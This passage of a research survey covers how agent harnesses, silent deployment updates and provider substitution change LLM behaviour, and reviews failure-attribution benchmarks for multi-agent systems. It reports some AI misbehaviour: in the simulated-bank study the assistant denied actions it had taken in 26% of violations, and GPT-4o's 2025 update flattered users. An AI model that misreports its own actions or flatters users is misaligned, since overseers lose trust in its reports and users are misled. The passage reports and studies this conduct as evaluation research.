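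Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, report a far larger role for the harness. In their test on 100 programming tasks, changing the harness produced 7.8 times as much variance as changing the model. Their design favoured that outcome, because they picked three models with nearly equal scores on a public ranking and three harnesses that ranged from a bare minimum to one with error recovery and checks at every step. They don't present 7.8 as a general figure, and it is best read as evidence that a harness can matter more than the choice among similar models.

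### Following the rules in a simulated bank

A bank needs to know whether its assistant breaks rules while working on a task, as well as whether it finishes the task. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested both in a simulated bank whose operations manual paraphrases EU rules on matters such as consumer credit, payments and money laundering. Four open-weight models each handled 156 customer cases in each of five harnesses, for a total of 3,120 conversations. A case counted as correct if the assistant took no forbidden action, sent no forbidden message and omitted no required action.

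In the first harness, the bank's own software ran the necessary checks in advance, and the model made a decision from the resulting file. The other four let the model call tools one at a time. The plain version of these had the manual in the model's context. Another made the model search for the relevant rules, a third added a long, harmless customer history, and the last had a second copy of the same model review every action and message before it took effect.

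| Model | Checks run in advance | Plain tool use | Rules found by search | Long customer history | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4-flash | 88.5% | 84.6% | 89.7% | 85.9% | 92.9% |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 88.5% | 88.5% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| qwen3.8-flash-next | 91.7% | 89.7% | 82.1% | 88.5% | 93.6% |
| gemma-4-31b | 93.6% | 92.3% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 92.3% |
| All four | 90.5% | 88.8% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 92.1% |

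Averaged over the models, the best and worst harnesses differ by less than five points. The gap is 11.5 points for qwen3.8-flash-next, which was the most compliant model when it had a reviewer and the least compliant when it had to search for the rules. The harness made no detectable difference for deepseek-v4.1-flash.

The statistics don't quite show that the harness matters for some models and not for others. A significant effect for one model and a non-significant one for another can arise by chance even if the true effects are equal. The proper test is of the interaction, meaning whether the harness's effect differs between models. It gave p = 0.07, just short of the usual threshold of 0.05, so Huyut calls the evidence suggestive. Most of the rules were also so easy that the models almost always followed them, which left few cases in which harnesses could differ.

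The reviewer's effect is better established. As Huyut had predicted, it reduced the share of cases with violations, from 9.6% to 6.4%. It did not make the assistant refuse more legitimate requests. The long customer history raised violations slightly, from 9.6% to 11.1%. Huyut also changed the prompts in half the cases, telling the assistant that the bank would judge it on customer satisfaction and sales, and having the customer claim to be in a hurry. The violation rate was 9.7% in these cases and 8.8% in the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

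No harness fixed the model's errors on rules that required counting days, such as the 14-day limit for withdrawing from a credit agreement. The reviewer did not help with that limit at all, probably because the reviewer was the same model and made the same mistake. Ordinary code that calculates the date would be a better safeguard.

Anyone reading only the conversations would have missed some violations, because in 26% of violations the assistant denied doing something it had done. Typically it processed a late withdrawal and then, when the customer asked for an exception, replied that the deadline had passed and it could not process the withdrawal. The share was 41% in the harness that ran checks in advance. There the model wrote its list of actions and its message in a single reply, and in several cases it corrected the date calculation in the message after it had already committed to the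 withdrawal in the list. The percentages are approximate, because two language models served as judges and the customer's second message followed a script that assumed a refusal.

### Running the same configuration again

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same system can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. A comparison of two harnesses therefore needs to show that they differ by more than two runs of the same harness do. Liu and Han (2026) supplied this missing control in *What Does a Harness Buy?* by running the same configuration on the same tasks again, which they call a rerun.

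One study tested seven models in three widely used coding harnesses, Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. Most of the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems with tests that check each repair. On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the harness switched 13% of tasks between pass and fail in the median comparison. Running the same harness again also changed 13%, while swapping the model changed 26%.

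The similarity extended beyond the totals to the files the system edited, which were nearly the same after a harness swap as after a rerun. Liu and Han also checked whether a harness reliably did better on particular tasks. For two models, they looked at the tasks on which only one of a pair of harnesses succeeded in each of two runs. The same harness succeeded both times on five tasks, and the other harness succeeded the second time on seven, which is about what chance would produce.

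One of their results shows how easily a single run can mislead. With the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on a larger set of 445 tasks, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. A team that had done only the second run could have published that gap as a finding. Over both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

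Small test sets make differences between harnesses harder to detect. Liu and Han calculate that with 45 tasks, a true difference of 13 points between two harnesses would be statistically significant only about half the time. With 445 tasks, a difference of 5 points would be significant four times in five. Their study therefore rules out large average differences between these harnesses, but smaller ones could still exist for a given model.

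It also found clear exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode solved 8 to 9 points fewer of the 445 tasks than the other two harnesses, probably because of a limit on the length of a single response. When a response hit the limit, Claude Code asked the model to continue, but OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended this way failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs.

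### How the findings fit together

Much of the apparent conflict between Liu and Han's result and the others comes from differences in what each study measured. An average over several models can hide large effects for individual ones. OpenCode's deficit with one model and its lead with another partly cancel, and averaged over all seven models on the hardest tasks, no two harnesses differed significantly. Huyut's averages hide qwen3.8-flash-next's 11.5-point gap in the same way. The average is a reasonable guide for someone choosing a harness for many different models, but a company that runs one model in one harness needs the result for that pair.

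The kind of task and the harnesses also matter. Liu and Han compared finished products, mostly on software repair, while Wang and colleagues used smaller models on long medical tasks where a missing summary could end the run. But *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects even on software repair. The study ran each combination of model and harness four times on 45 SWE-bench tasks. MiniMax M3 solved an average of 63% of the tasks in OpenCode and 31% in Codex CLI, while DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 32% and 36%, so which model scored higher depended on the harness. With four repetitions, luck is unlikely to explain MiniMax M3's 32-point gap.

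Part of such a gap may come from how the researchers connected the harness to the benchmark. Liu and Han mention a study in which the same harness scored 19% with a minimal connection and 73% with a full one. Separating the effect of the harness from that of the connection matters more to someone ranking harnesses than to a user, who gets the result of the whole arrangement, including any poor connections.

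Scores also leave out much of what a harness changes. Hagar's experiment had no such score, because an answer can be equally correct whether it cites Reuters or Fox News. A benchmark that marked only the answers would have missed the change in sources. In the bank case, a test that checked only the final message would have counted many violations as correct refusals.

How often a system delivers an answer can vary separately from how good its answers are. On Wang and colleagues' calculation and record-search tasks, the harnesses differed by up to 54 percentage points in how often they produced an answer, but on the questions that every harness answered, their scores were usually within 6 points of one another. *When Agents Fail* reports that, with the model Kimi K2.7 on a set of office tasks, Codex CLI finished every run properly and submitted work that could be marked, yet scored 12 out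 of 100. Another harness, DeepAgents, finished properly in 53% of runs but scored 59.

Harnesses also differ in cost, which a score does not show. Liu and Han found that with GLM-5.3-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks, each solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in the number solved. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens (word fragments) of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with 7,000 for OpenCode and 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But the harness with the shortest instructions was not always the cheapest, because it needed more steps with some models.

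### Naming the harness in a benchmark result

Benchmark tables usually list a score for each model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues object that readers take these tables to rank models, when they rank combinations of a model and a harness, the software that runs the model. In one of their examples, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in the SWE-bench Pro benchmark in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is larger than the 4.9 points separating the six leading models in the standard harness.

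They want every result to come with a "Harness Card" describing the tools, the handling of context and memory, the rules for retrying and stopping, any checks on the output, and the permissions. They accept two designs for comparing models. Testers can put all the models in one harness, or vary both the model and the harness and report how much each contributes. The smallest version of the second design is a two-by-two grid like the one for models A and B.

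Using one harness for every model is simpler, but the choice of harness can favour one of them. Li and colleagues found that Claude looked far weaker than GPT in PI but slightly stronger in OpenHands. Because they ran each cell of their grid only once, they can't separate a true interaction from luck. Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran each cell twice and counted six changes of ranking between pairs of models. Several of these depended on differences of half a point, which is one success in 200 attempts (100 tasks run twice). Liu and Han recommend reporting a rerun next to every harness difference, which would let readers see which rankings to take seriously.

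A company can compare a Harness Card with its own system before relying on a published score. The card is less useful to someone using a finished app, who usually can't see the app's harness and so can't tell whether it resembles the one on the card.

### The interface a tester uses

The same product name can also cover different configurations, depending on how a person reaches the model. Most people use Claude through Anthropic's app or website. Developers can instead send text to the model through a developer interface, supplying their own instructions and tools. Researchers often prefer this route because they can use a program to send thousands of questions and record the answers.

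NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a dispute over whether the interface used in a test affected Claude's results. In a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, 14% of the answers about voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic responded that part of the test had used its developer interface, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it had found similar results on the web interface.

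Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because a safeguard in the app's harness may not apply to a program that bypasses the app. But if the nonprofit's web results were comparable, the missing safeguards can't account for much of Claude's error rate. Testers could check this by putting the same questions to both interfaces on the same days and repeating each set several times. A gap between the interfaces would be meaningful only if it exceeded the gap between repeats. A voter needs the app's error rate, which may change with the next update, while a company building a voting guide on the developer interface needs the error rate with its own instructions and tools.

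## How updates change behaviour after release

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, got worse for many users between early March and 20 April 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem Anthropic published that April, traces the decline to three changes in the harness, not the models. People who used the same models through the developer interface were not affected.

### Three changes to Claude Code

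| Change | In force (2026) | Models | What Anthropic wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium instead of high reasoning effort by default | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Shorter waits, since the interface sometimes seemed frozen |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | A single deletion, to make resuming quicker and cheaper |
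| A length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Less wordy output from Opus 4.7 |

Reasoning effort controls how much reasoning the model writes out before it answers or acts. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits. The company later called the change to medium effort the wrong trade-off.

The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, so the context on later turns includes the reasons for earlier edits. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back after an hour or more. Instead, the software deleted it on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. The model went on editing files without a record of why it had started, and users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself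 and chose odd tools.

The length limit asked for at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task required more.

What a user met depended on the date and on their habits.

| User | 1 April | 9 April | 18 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings, new session for each task | Medium effort | No fault | Length limit |
| Default settings, returns to sessions after an hour or more | Medium effort and lost reasoning | Lost reasoning | Length limit |
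| Effort set to high, new session for each task | No fault | No fault | Length limit |
| Own software on the developer interface | No fault | No fault | No fault |

On 9 April, the first user would have said that Claude Code had recovered and the second that it was still broken, and both would have been right. On 18 April, users who had just switched to Opus 4.7 could easily have blamed the new model, because it came out on the same day as the length limit.

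### Why the cause took weeks to find

Anthropic began investigating in early March. Because each change affected different users at different times, the complaints together looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, and at first the company couldn't tell them from the usual variation in feedback.

The deletion bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of software test and the staff's own use of the product. Many staff were running a different build from the public one. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to catch. One concerned message queues and ran only on internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so even tests of the public build did not reveal it. Finding the root cause took more than a week.

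Anthropic describes idle sessions as a corner case. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) counted 11 of them open on his computer and estimated that he spends more time in such sessions than in new ones. A test suite that used only new sessions would leave out most of his use.

The length limit passed several weeks of internal tests. Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests only during the investigation, and one of those tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A drop that small is hard to detect because the number of test tasks needed grows with the inverse square of the difference. Liu and Han calculated that 445 tasks are enough to detect a 5-point difference fairly reliably, so detecting a 3-point drop would take roughly 1,200. Anthropic has since promised to run broad tests for each model whenever it changes the system prompt, release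 changes more gradually, and have more staff use the public build.

### What users could work out for themselves

Some users had measured the decline before Anthropic explained it. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) analyses 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April. Claude wrote the analysis from the developer's own logs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* credits an audit with the same totals to Stella Laurenzo. The agent read 6.6 files for every edit up to 12 February, but 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%.

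These figures come from records of what the agent did, so they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the code, but they are much weaker evidence about why the ratio fell. It was already falling in mid-February, about two weeks before the first change in the postmortem. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (bcherny on the forum Hacker News) pointed to the medium effort setting and to adaptive thinking, a mode in which the model determines how long to reason. Of the two, only adaptive thinking, which became the default on 9 February, came early enough to explain the start of the fall. But it arrived with Opus 4.6, and the logs can't separate their effects.

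The user's work was also changing, from a few sessions at once in February to ten or more across many projects in March. The ratio had already dropped from 21.8 to 6.3 from the first week of the logs to the second, before any of the changes that Anthropic or Cherny listed, so it evidently varies a lot with the task.

In another post, Cherny said he suspected adaptive thinking, a possible cause that the postmortem leaves out. He had read five transcripts from a dissatisfied user and reported that every request had used high effort, but the turns with invented facts, such as a false version number, contained no reasoning. He suggested turning adaptive thinking off. One user who did so reported a huge improvement, but another soon had similar failures again.

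Many users complained that they had not been told about changes. Fortune (2026) reports that users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response and that several cancelled their subscriptions. InfoQ quotes a commenter who found it deceptive to publish benchmark results and then change the system prompt used to obtain them. Announcements only partly solve this problem. Anthropic had announced the medium effort setting in a dialog box inside the product, yet one user replied to Cherny that they learned of it only after output quality had collapsed and they had lost about a day's work.

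### Two cases from 2025

A year before the Claude Code change, which affected only the harness, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to the model itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT-4o update, which finished rolling out on 25 April 2025, made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions.

OpenAI trains its models partly with reward signals, scores that make highly rated kinds of response more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. Stored memory may also have contributed. It made the flattery worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

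The update did well on OpenAI's tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it in advance liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. User approval had influenced both the training and the decision to release, so more of it could not have exposed the problem. OpenAI did not announce the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. On the night of 27 April, it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

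*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites statements from xAI, the developer of Grok, and one of its engineers about three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates put altered system prompts live in Grok on X. On that account, the problem was who could edit the prompt and who checked the edit, and better training of the model would not have prevented it. The paper also mentions faults in Anthropic's servers in 2025, which degraded Claude's responses for weeks and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Users can't tell these causes apart, because they see only that the answers have got worse.

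### How outsiders test for a silent change

People who can't inspect a system can still send it the same questions on two dates and compare the answers. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) did this with the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1% on 1,000 questions about whether a number was prime, but GPT-4 improved on questions that required combining several facts.

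The drop in accuracy is less informative than it looks because it reflects a change in how the model tended to answer. The June version called almost every number composite, which was enough to score about 50% because half the numbers were prime. A test with a different mix of numbers would have given a very different score. The June version had also stopped working step by step when asked to, and its average response shrank from 638 characters to 4.

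A more general method compares whole samples of text instead of scores. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect responses to the same prompts from two sources, P and Q. These can be a published model and a company that claims to serve it, or one service on two dates. They then measure how similar the responses are within each source and between the two:

difference = (average similarity within P) + (average similarity within Q) − 2 × (average similarity between P and Q)

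Similarity means the number of positions at which two responses contain the same word fragment. Suppose the responses are single words, and P answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" otherwise, while Q gives each answer half the time. Two responses from P match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two from Q match with probability 0.5, as do one from P and one from Q. The difference is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. If Q also answered "yes" 80% of the time, the difference would be zero. Samples can still differ by chance, so the method shuffles the responses between the two groups many times to find out how large a difference chance alone produces.

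With about ten responses to each of 25 prompts, the test detected a typical alteration 77% of the time. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve a model, and found that 11 gave different responses from the Llama models Meta had released. Different responses are not necessarily worse. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the test on resellers, warns that passing does not prove a company is serving the right model, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

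Frequent monitoring needs a cheaper test. Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts where two words are almost equally likely to begin the model's response. At the minimum randomness setting, a model starts its response to most prompts with the same word every time. On these prompts it alternates between the two, and a tiny change to the model is enough to make it favour one. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. In one case, the provider's public changelog confirmed that the provider had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Hourly checks would cost about 50 cents per endpoint per year. The test detects that something changed but doesn't show whether a user would care.

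*API-TAIL* (2026), a method from October 2026, addresses a harder problem. A company may send only a tenth of requests to a cheaper model, and honest companies also differ in their settings, which can look like cheating. The tester runs the advertised model locally and calculates how surprising each returned response is for that model:

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

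The surprise of a word fragment is the negative logarithm of its probability. Legitimate differences in settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the method first adjusts the assumed level of randomness until the scores centre on zero. It then counts the responses with z above 3, which are more likely to have come from another model, and compares that count with the count under legitimate settings.

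The method checks whether an endpoint is serving the advertised model, using 200 requests that cost less than 16 cents in total. In tests on 26 honest endpoints, it raised a false alarm at most 7% of the time. When another model answered a tenth of the requests, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It never detected the substitution in one setting, where the substitute was an earlier release of the same model. The method requires a copy of the advertised model, which outsiders don't have for Claude or GPT.

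None of these tests would have detected the changes to Claude Code if run on the developer interface, which was unaffected. An outsider would have had to run Claude Code itself on a fixed set of tasks and, to catch the deletion bug, also leave a session idle for an hour.

Settings can also hide a change in the model. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) first reran the unchanged model and reported how large a change the test could have missed. He then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning switched on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, it behaved steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Kaplan changed the model deliberately and saw this effect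 in only one model, but it is a reason to retest a system when a company lowers its reasoning effort.

### Thirty-five releases of one harness

Harnesses change far more often than models. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) counted between 1.5 and 18 releases a week for five open-source coding harnesses, compared with 0.8 for the code editor VS Code. Claude Code is updated at a similar pace. Anthropic's *Changelog* lists version 2.1.113 on 17 April 2026 and 2.1.114 the next day.

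Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 35 successive versions of one harness, Qwen Code, with a single self-hosted model. Each version attempted the same 50 software repairs twice. The success rate averaged 30.5% and showed no significant trend. Token use rose by over 70%, from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest.

Individual releases scored between 23% and 39%, but much of that range is probably luck. Two runs of the same release disagreed on 12% of tasks, and at that rate the scores of 35 equally good releases would spread over roughly ten points. The rise in token use is much clearer. One release, published a day after its predecessor, used 52% more tokens to solve the same share of tasks. It had passed all the project's automated checks, which tested whether the software ran, not how well the agent worked. The study may understate the progress of the later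 releases, since developers often tune a harness for newer models than the one tested.

### How much evidence survives an update

Evidence about an old configuration is still useful if someone can limit how much the new one differs. Suppose that the expense assistant gets an update after the accountant's clean review of 300 claims, which put the error rate below about 1%. Let d be the share of claims that the new version would file differently. Every new error is either an old error or one of these changed claims, so

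new error rate ≤ old error rate + d

The employer can have the new version reprocess 3,000 old claims without submitting them, and use ordinary software to compare the amounts and categories with the earlier results. If none differ, the 3/n rule puts d below about 0.1%, and the new error rate is below about 1.1%. (Each bound has 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90% confidence.) If some differ, the accountant needs to check only those, and comparing two results takes much less work than checking one. The method works less well for written advice, where two good answers rarely match word for word. It also covers only the conditions of the replay, so a replay in fresh sessions would not have triggered the deletion bug.

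Developers can reduce the risk of changes by requesting a fixed model version and keeping an old harness, but companies can still alter how they serve the model. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a fixed version used its reasoning step in 59% of repeated trials in June, while the closest setup the researchers could recover in August used it in all of them. Names that don't specify a fixed version give even less assurance. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares tests of GPT-5 under the same name in August and October 2025. Harmful behaviours, such as sycophancy, far outnumbered helpful ones in August, but the balance was reversed in October. GPT-4o gave similar results both times, which makes a difference in method a less likely explanation. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes changes in how a model is served from changes to the model itself,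 and either can leave an audit out of date.

People who use a finished app can rarely keep it on one version or rerun old tasks. Past results are still a fair guide to general ability, which barely changed over 35 releases of Qwen Code. But they are a poor guide to cost, habits such as flattery, and failures that occur only under particular conditions, because a small update can change any of these without changing the average score.

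## Finding the step that caused a failure

When an AI system fails, its builders need to know what to repair. Failure attribution is the search for the agent and the step that caused a particular run to fail. It is most difficult in multi-agent systems, where each agent is a model with its own instructions and tools and passes its results to others. The evidence is the trace, the recorded sequence of contexts, model calls, tool calls and results in the run. Averages over many runs, such as the variance shares for models and harnesses, can't identify the cause of a single failure, because a harness that rarely causes failures may still have caused this one.

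Agents pass each other fluent text, so a mistake can look reasonable when it occurs and become visible only many steps later. Researchers also define "caused" differently, and the definition they choose can change which agent they find at fault.

### Three criteria and one example

The simplest criterion picks the earliest step that contains an error. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) gives the example of ProcessBench, a collection of mathematical solutions whose labels mark the first wrong step.

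*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) defines another criterion. A step in a failed run is a decisive error if the run succeeds when that step is corrected and the run continues from there. Several steps may pass this test, so the criterion is the earliest one that does.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the point of no return, the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. Write Tₜ for the trace up to and including step t, C(Tₜ) for the set of ways the system could continue from there, and Ω for the outcome of a complete run, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The responsible step is then

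t* = min { t : Ω(Tₜ ⊕ T′) = 0 for every T′ in C(Tₜ) }

where ⊕ joins a continuation to the steps already taken. The responsible agent is the one that acted at step t*.

Under these criteria, the first error always comes no later than the decisive error, which comes no later than the point of no return. The decisive error is itself a mistake, so the first error can't come after it. Just before the point of no return, the run could still have succeeded, but only with a different action at that step. Correcting that step could therefore rescue the run, if what follows goes well, so the decisive error can't come after it.

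Suppose that an employee asks a team of three agents for the nightly hotel cap in Zurich on 12 March 2026.

| Step | Agent | What its context contains | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | The employee's request | Tells the searcher to find the cap for 12 March 2025 |
| 2 | Searcher | The planner's instruction | Retrieves the 2025 travel policy |
| 3 | Writer | The employee's request and the 2025 policy | Gives the 2025 cap as the answer |

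The planner made the first error, which was also the decisive one, because the right date would have led to the right policy and presumably the right answer. But the run could still have succeeded after steps 1 and 2, because the writer had both dates in its context and could have requested another search. Failure became inevitable only when the writer submitted its answer, so the writer is responsible under the point-of-no-return criterion. The searcher found what it was told to find and is not at fault under any of these definitions.

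Small changes to the example produce different answers.

| Criterion | Original example | The searcher makes a harmless slip before the planner starts | Only the planner sees the employee's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| First error | Planner | Searcher | Planner |
| Decisive error | Planner | Planner | Planner |
| Point of no return | Writer | Writer | Planner |

In the last column, every agent produces the same text as in the original example, but the writer had no way of noticing the contradiction. So nothing after step 1 could have prevented the failure. Someone who reads only the agents' outputs can't tell the two cases apart.

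Chen and colleagues also consider each agent's role. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent whose job is to check facts misses it, they hold the checker responsible, because the system could have recovered until then. In the hotel example, the writer is clearly responsible under this rule only if checking the date was part of the writer's job.

### From Who&When to full traces

Who&When, a benchmark from May 2025, was the starting point for measuring how well language models can find the cause of a failure. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, and experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive error in each run. Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, produced 58 of the runs, and the rest came from teams of agents that the program Captain-Agent assembled automatically.

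The benchmark came with three methods. In the all-at-once method, a language model reads the whole log and names the agent and step responsible for the failure. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it labels as the error. In binary search, it chooses which half of the log contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on, so a log of 128 steps takes seven choices. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. The agent is easier to guess because there are fewer agents than steps. According to Liao and colleagues, a random choice on the Magentic-One runs finds the right agent 12% of the time and the right step 4%.

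Who&When's logs record what the agents wrote but omit some of what they received. Chen and colleagues judged that developers could not reliably find the cause of at least 21% of Who&When's failures from such logs. They built another benchmark, TraceElephant, to supply the missing inputs. A small program between each system and its model recorded every request and response, and the traces also include the agents' instructions and the system's code. The 220 failed runs come from Magentic-One, Captain-Agent and SWE-Agent. SWE-Agent is a software repair system with a single agent, whose planning and tool-use parts count as separate components.

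The most accurate method that used only the recorded traces allowed a model, GPT-4o, to look up individual steps as needed.

| What the model could use | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full trace and the ability to rerun the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The gain of up to 76% that Chen and colleagues report for full traces is relative, and the absolute gain in step accuracy is about 13 percentage points. For the results in the table, the model was also given the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, accuracy with full traces fell to 59.1% for identifying the agent and 26.1% for identifying the step.

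Rerunning the system added little. The method restarted the run at up to three suspect steps, each time with an input designed to prevent the suspected mistake, and checked whether the next three steps improved. It stopped there because many failures came from the system's design and correcting one step often didn't lead to success. The reruns therefore tested only whether a correction improved the next few steps, not whether it would have made the whole run succeed.

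Early mistakes were especially hard to find. In Magentic-One, step accuracy was 8% for failures in the first third of a run and 52% for those in the last third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may have no visible effect until much later, whereas a late failure often leaves a clear inconsistency nearby.

### The best results so far

Newer methods do better on Who&When. Liao and colleagues trace information backwards from the wrong answer to its sources, look separately for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress, and pick out at most four suspect steps. A language model then judges which repair would have made the run succeed. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a language model read the trace but use the model's internal signals instead of its written verdict. They trained a small network on 2,540 other runs to recognise the signals that accompany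 a step responsible for a failure.

| Runs | Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, Magentic-One | Liao and colleagues | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Who&When, Magentic-One | Jin and colleagues | – | 33.3% |
| Who&When, Captain-Agent | Liao and colleagues | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Who&When, Captain-Agent | Jin and colleagues | – | 45.4% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | Jin and colleagues | – | 27.0% |
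| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | Jin and colleagues | – | 35.7% |

Jin and colleagues also tested a newer general-purpose model, GPT-5.6 Luna, released in July 2026, with the original step-by-step method. It still found the right step in only 19% of the Magentic-One runs and 32% of the Captain-Agent runs in Who&When.

At these rates, a developer can use the methods to decide where to look first but shouldn't assume their first choice is correct. A shortlist is more dependable. On TraceElephant's Captain-Agent runs, Jin and colleagues' method ranked the responsible step in its top five 78% of the time.

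Scores are higher when researchers cause the failure themselves. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the beginning of a successful run exactly and then inserting a known fault. Jin and colleagues' method found the right step in 91.4% of the text-based runs they tested, but only after training on other runs from the same benchmark. GPT-5.6 Luna, without that training, reached 63.6%. Inserted faults can still be hard to find. In *VERSE* (2026), an automated supervisor named the exact step in 36.9% of 1,354 runs with one inserted fault. For 22.6% of 208 natural failures, its first choice was a step that human annotators had flagged.

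### Whether a single responsible step exists

Low accuracy may be partly due to the labels. Naagarajan and Streif looked for points of no return in τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop and success depends on the final state of a database. For each failed run, they searched for the earliest change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. In the main set of failures, all from one small model, 66 of 596 (11.1%) had such a step. Typically, the agent gave up while it could still have achieved the goal.

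The proportion was 36% for airline tasks and 2% for shop tasks within this set, and it ranged from 0% to 87% across all the agents and benchmarks tested. The point of no return is therefore a useful idea for harmful actions, such as cancelling the wrong booking, but it doesn't fit failures of omission well.

For omissions, the label marks the step where the agent gave up, usually near the end. On three of the sets, a rule that ignores the run's contents and always names the last step was right between 67% and 96% of the time. When Naagarajan and Streif kept only the failures with a verified point of no return, the rule did little better than chance. They recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule of this kind. On Who&When's Magentic-One runs, always naming the last step scores 12%, compared with 8.8% for the benchmark's own methods and about 33% for the newer ones.

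*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) questions the idea that a single step is responsible for a failure. Three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, all three marked 16.2%, and only one marked 56.1%. Some disagreements came from different ideas of the right approach. For example, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another might accept starting with code.

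Language models then ranked the steps, and In and colleagues scored each ranking by how well it matched the experts' votes, with 1 as a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the runs from the hand-designed system and 0.79 on the others, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. The researchers conclude that earlier benchmarks understated models' ability by accepting only one answer.

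That conclusion is plausible but probably too strong. Their score gives partial credit, so it isn't directly comparable to step accuracy. Their experts also worked without a shared definition of the correct course. Chen and colleagues' annotators, who had one, reached an agreement of 0.64 on the step before discussing any cases, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A shared definition seems to remove some of the disagreement, but not all. Many runs also contain more than one mistake. Naagarajan and Streif report that 81% of the traces in TRAIL, a benchmark that marks every error, have at least two.

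### Failures that no agent was responsible for preventing

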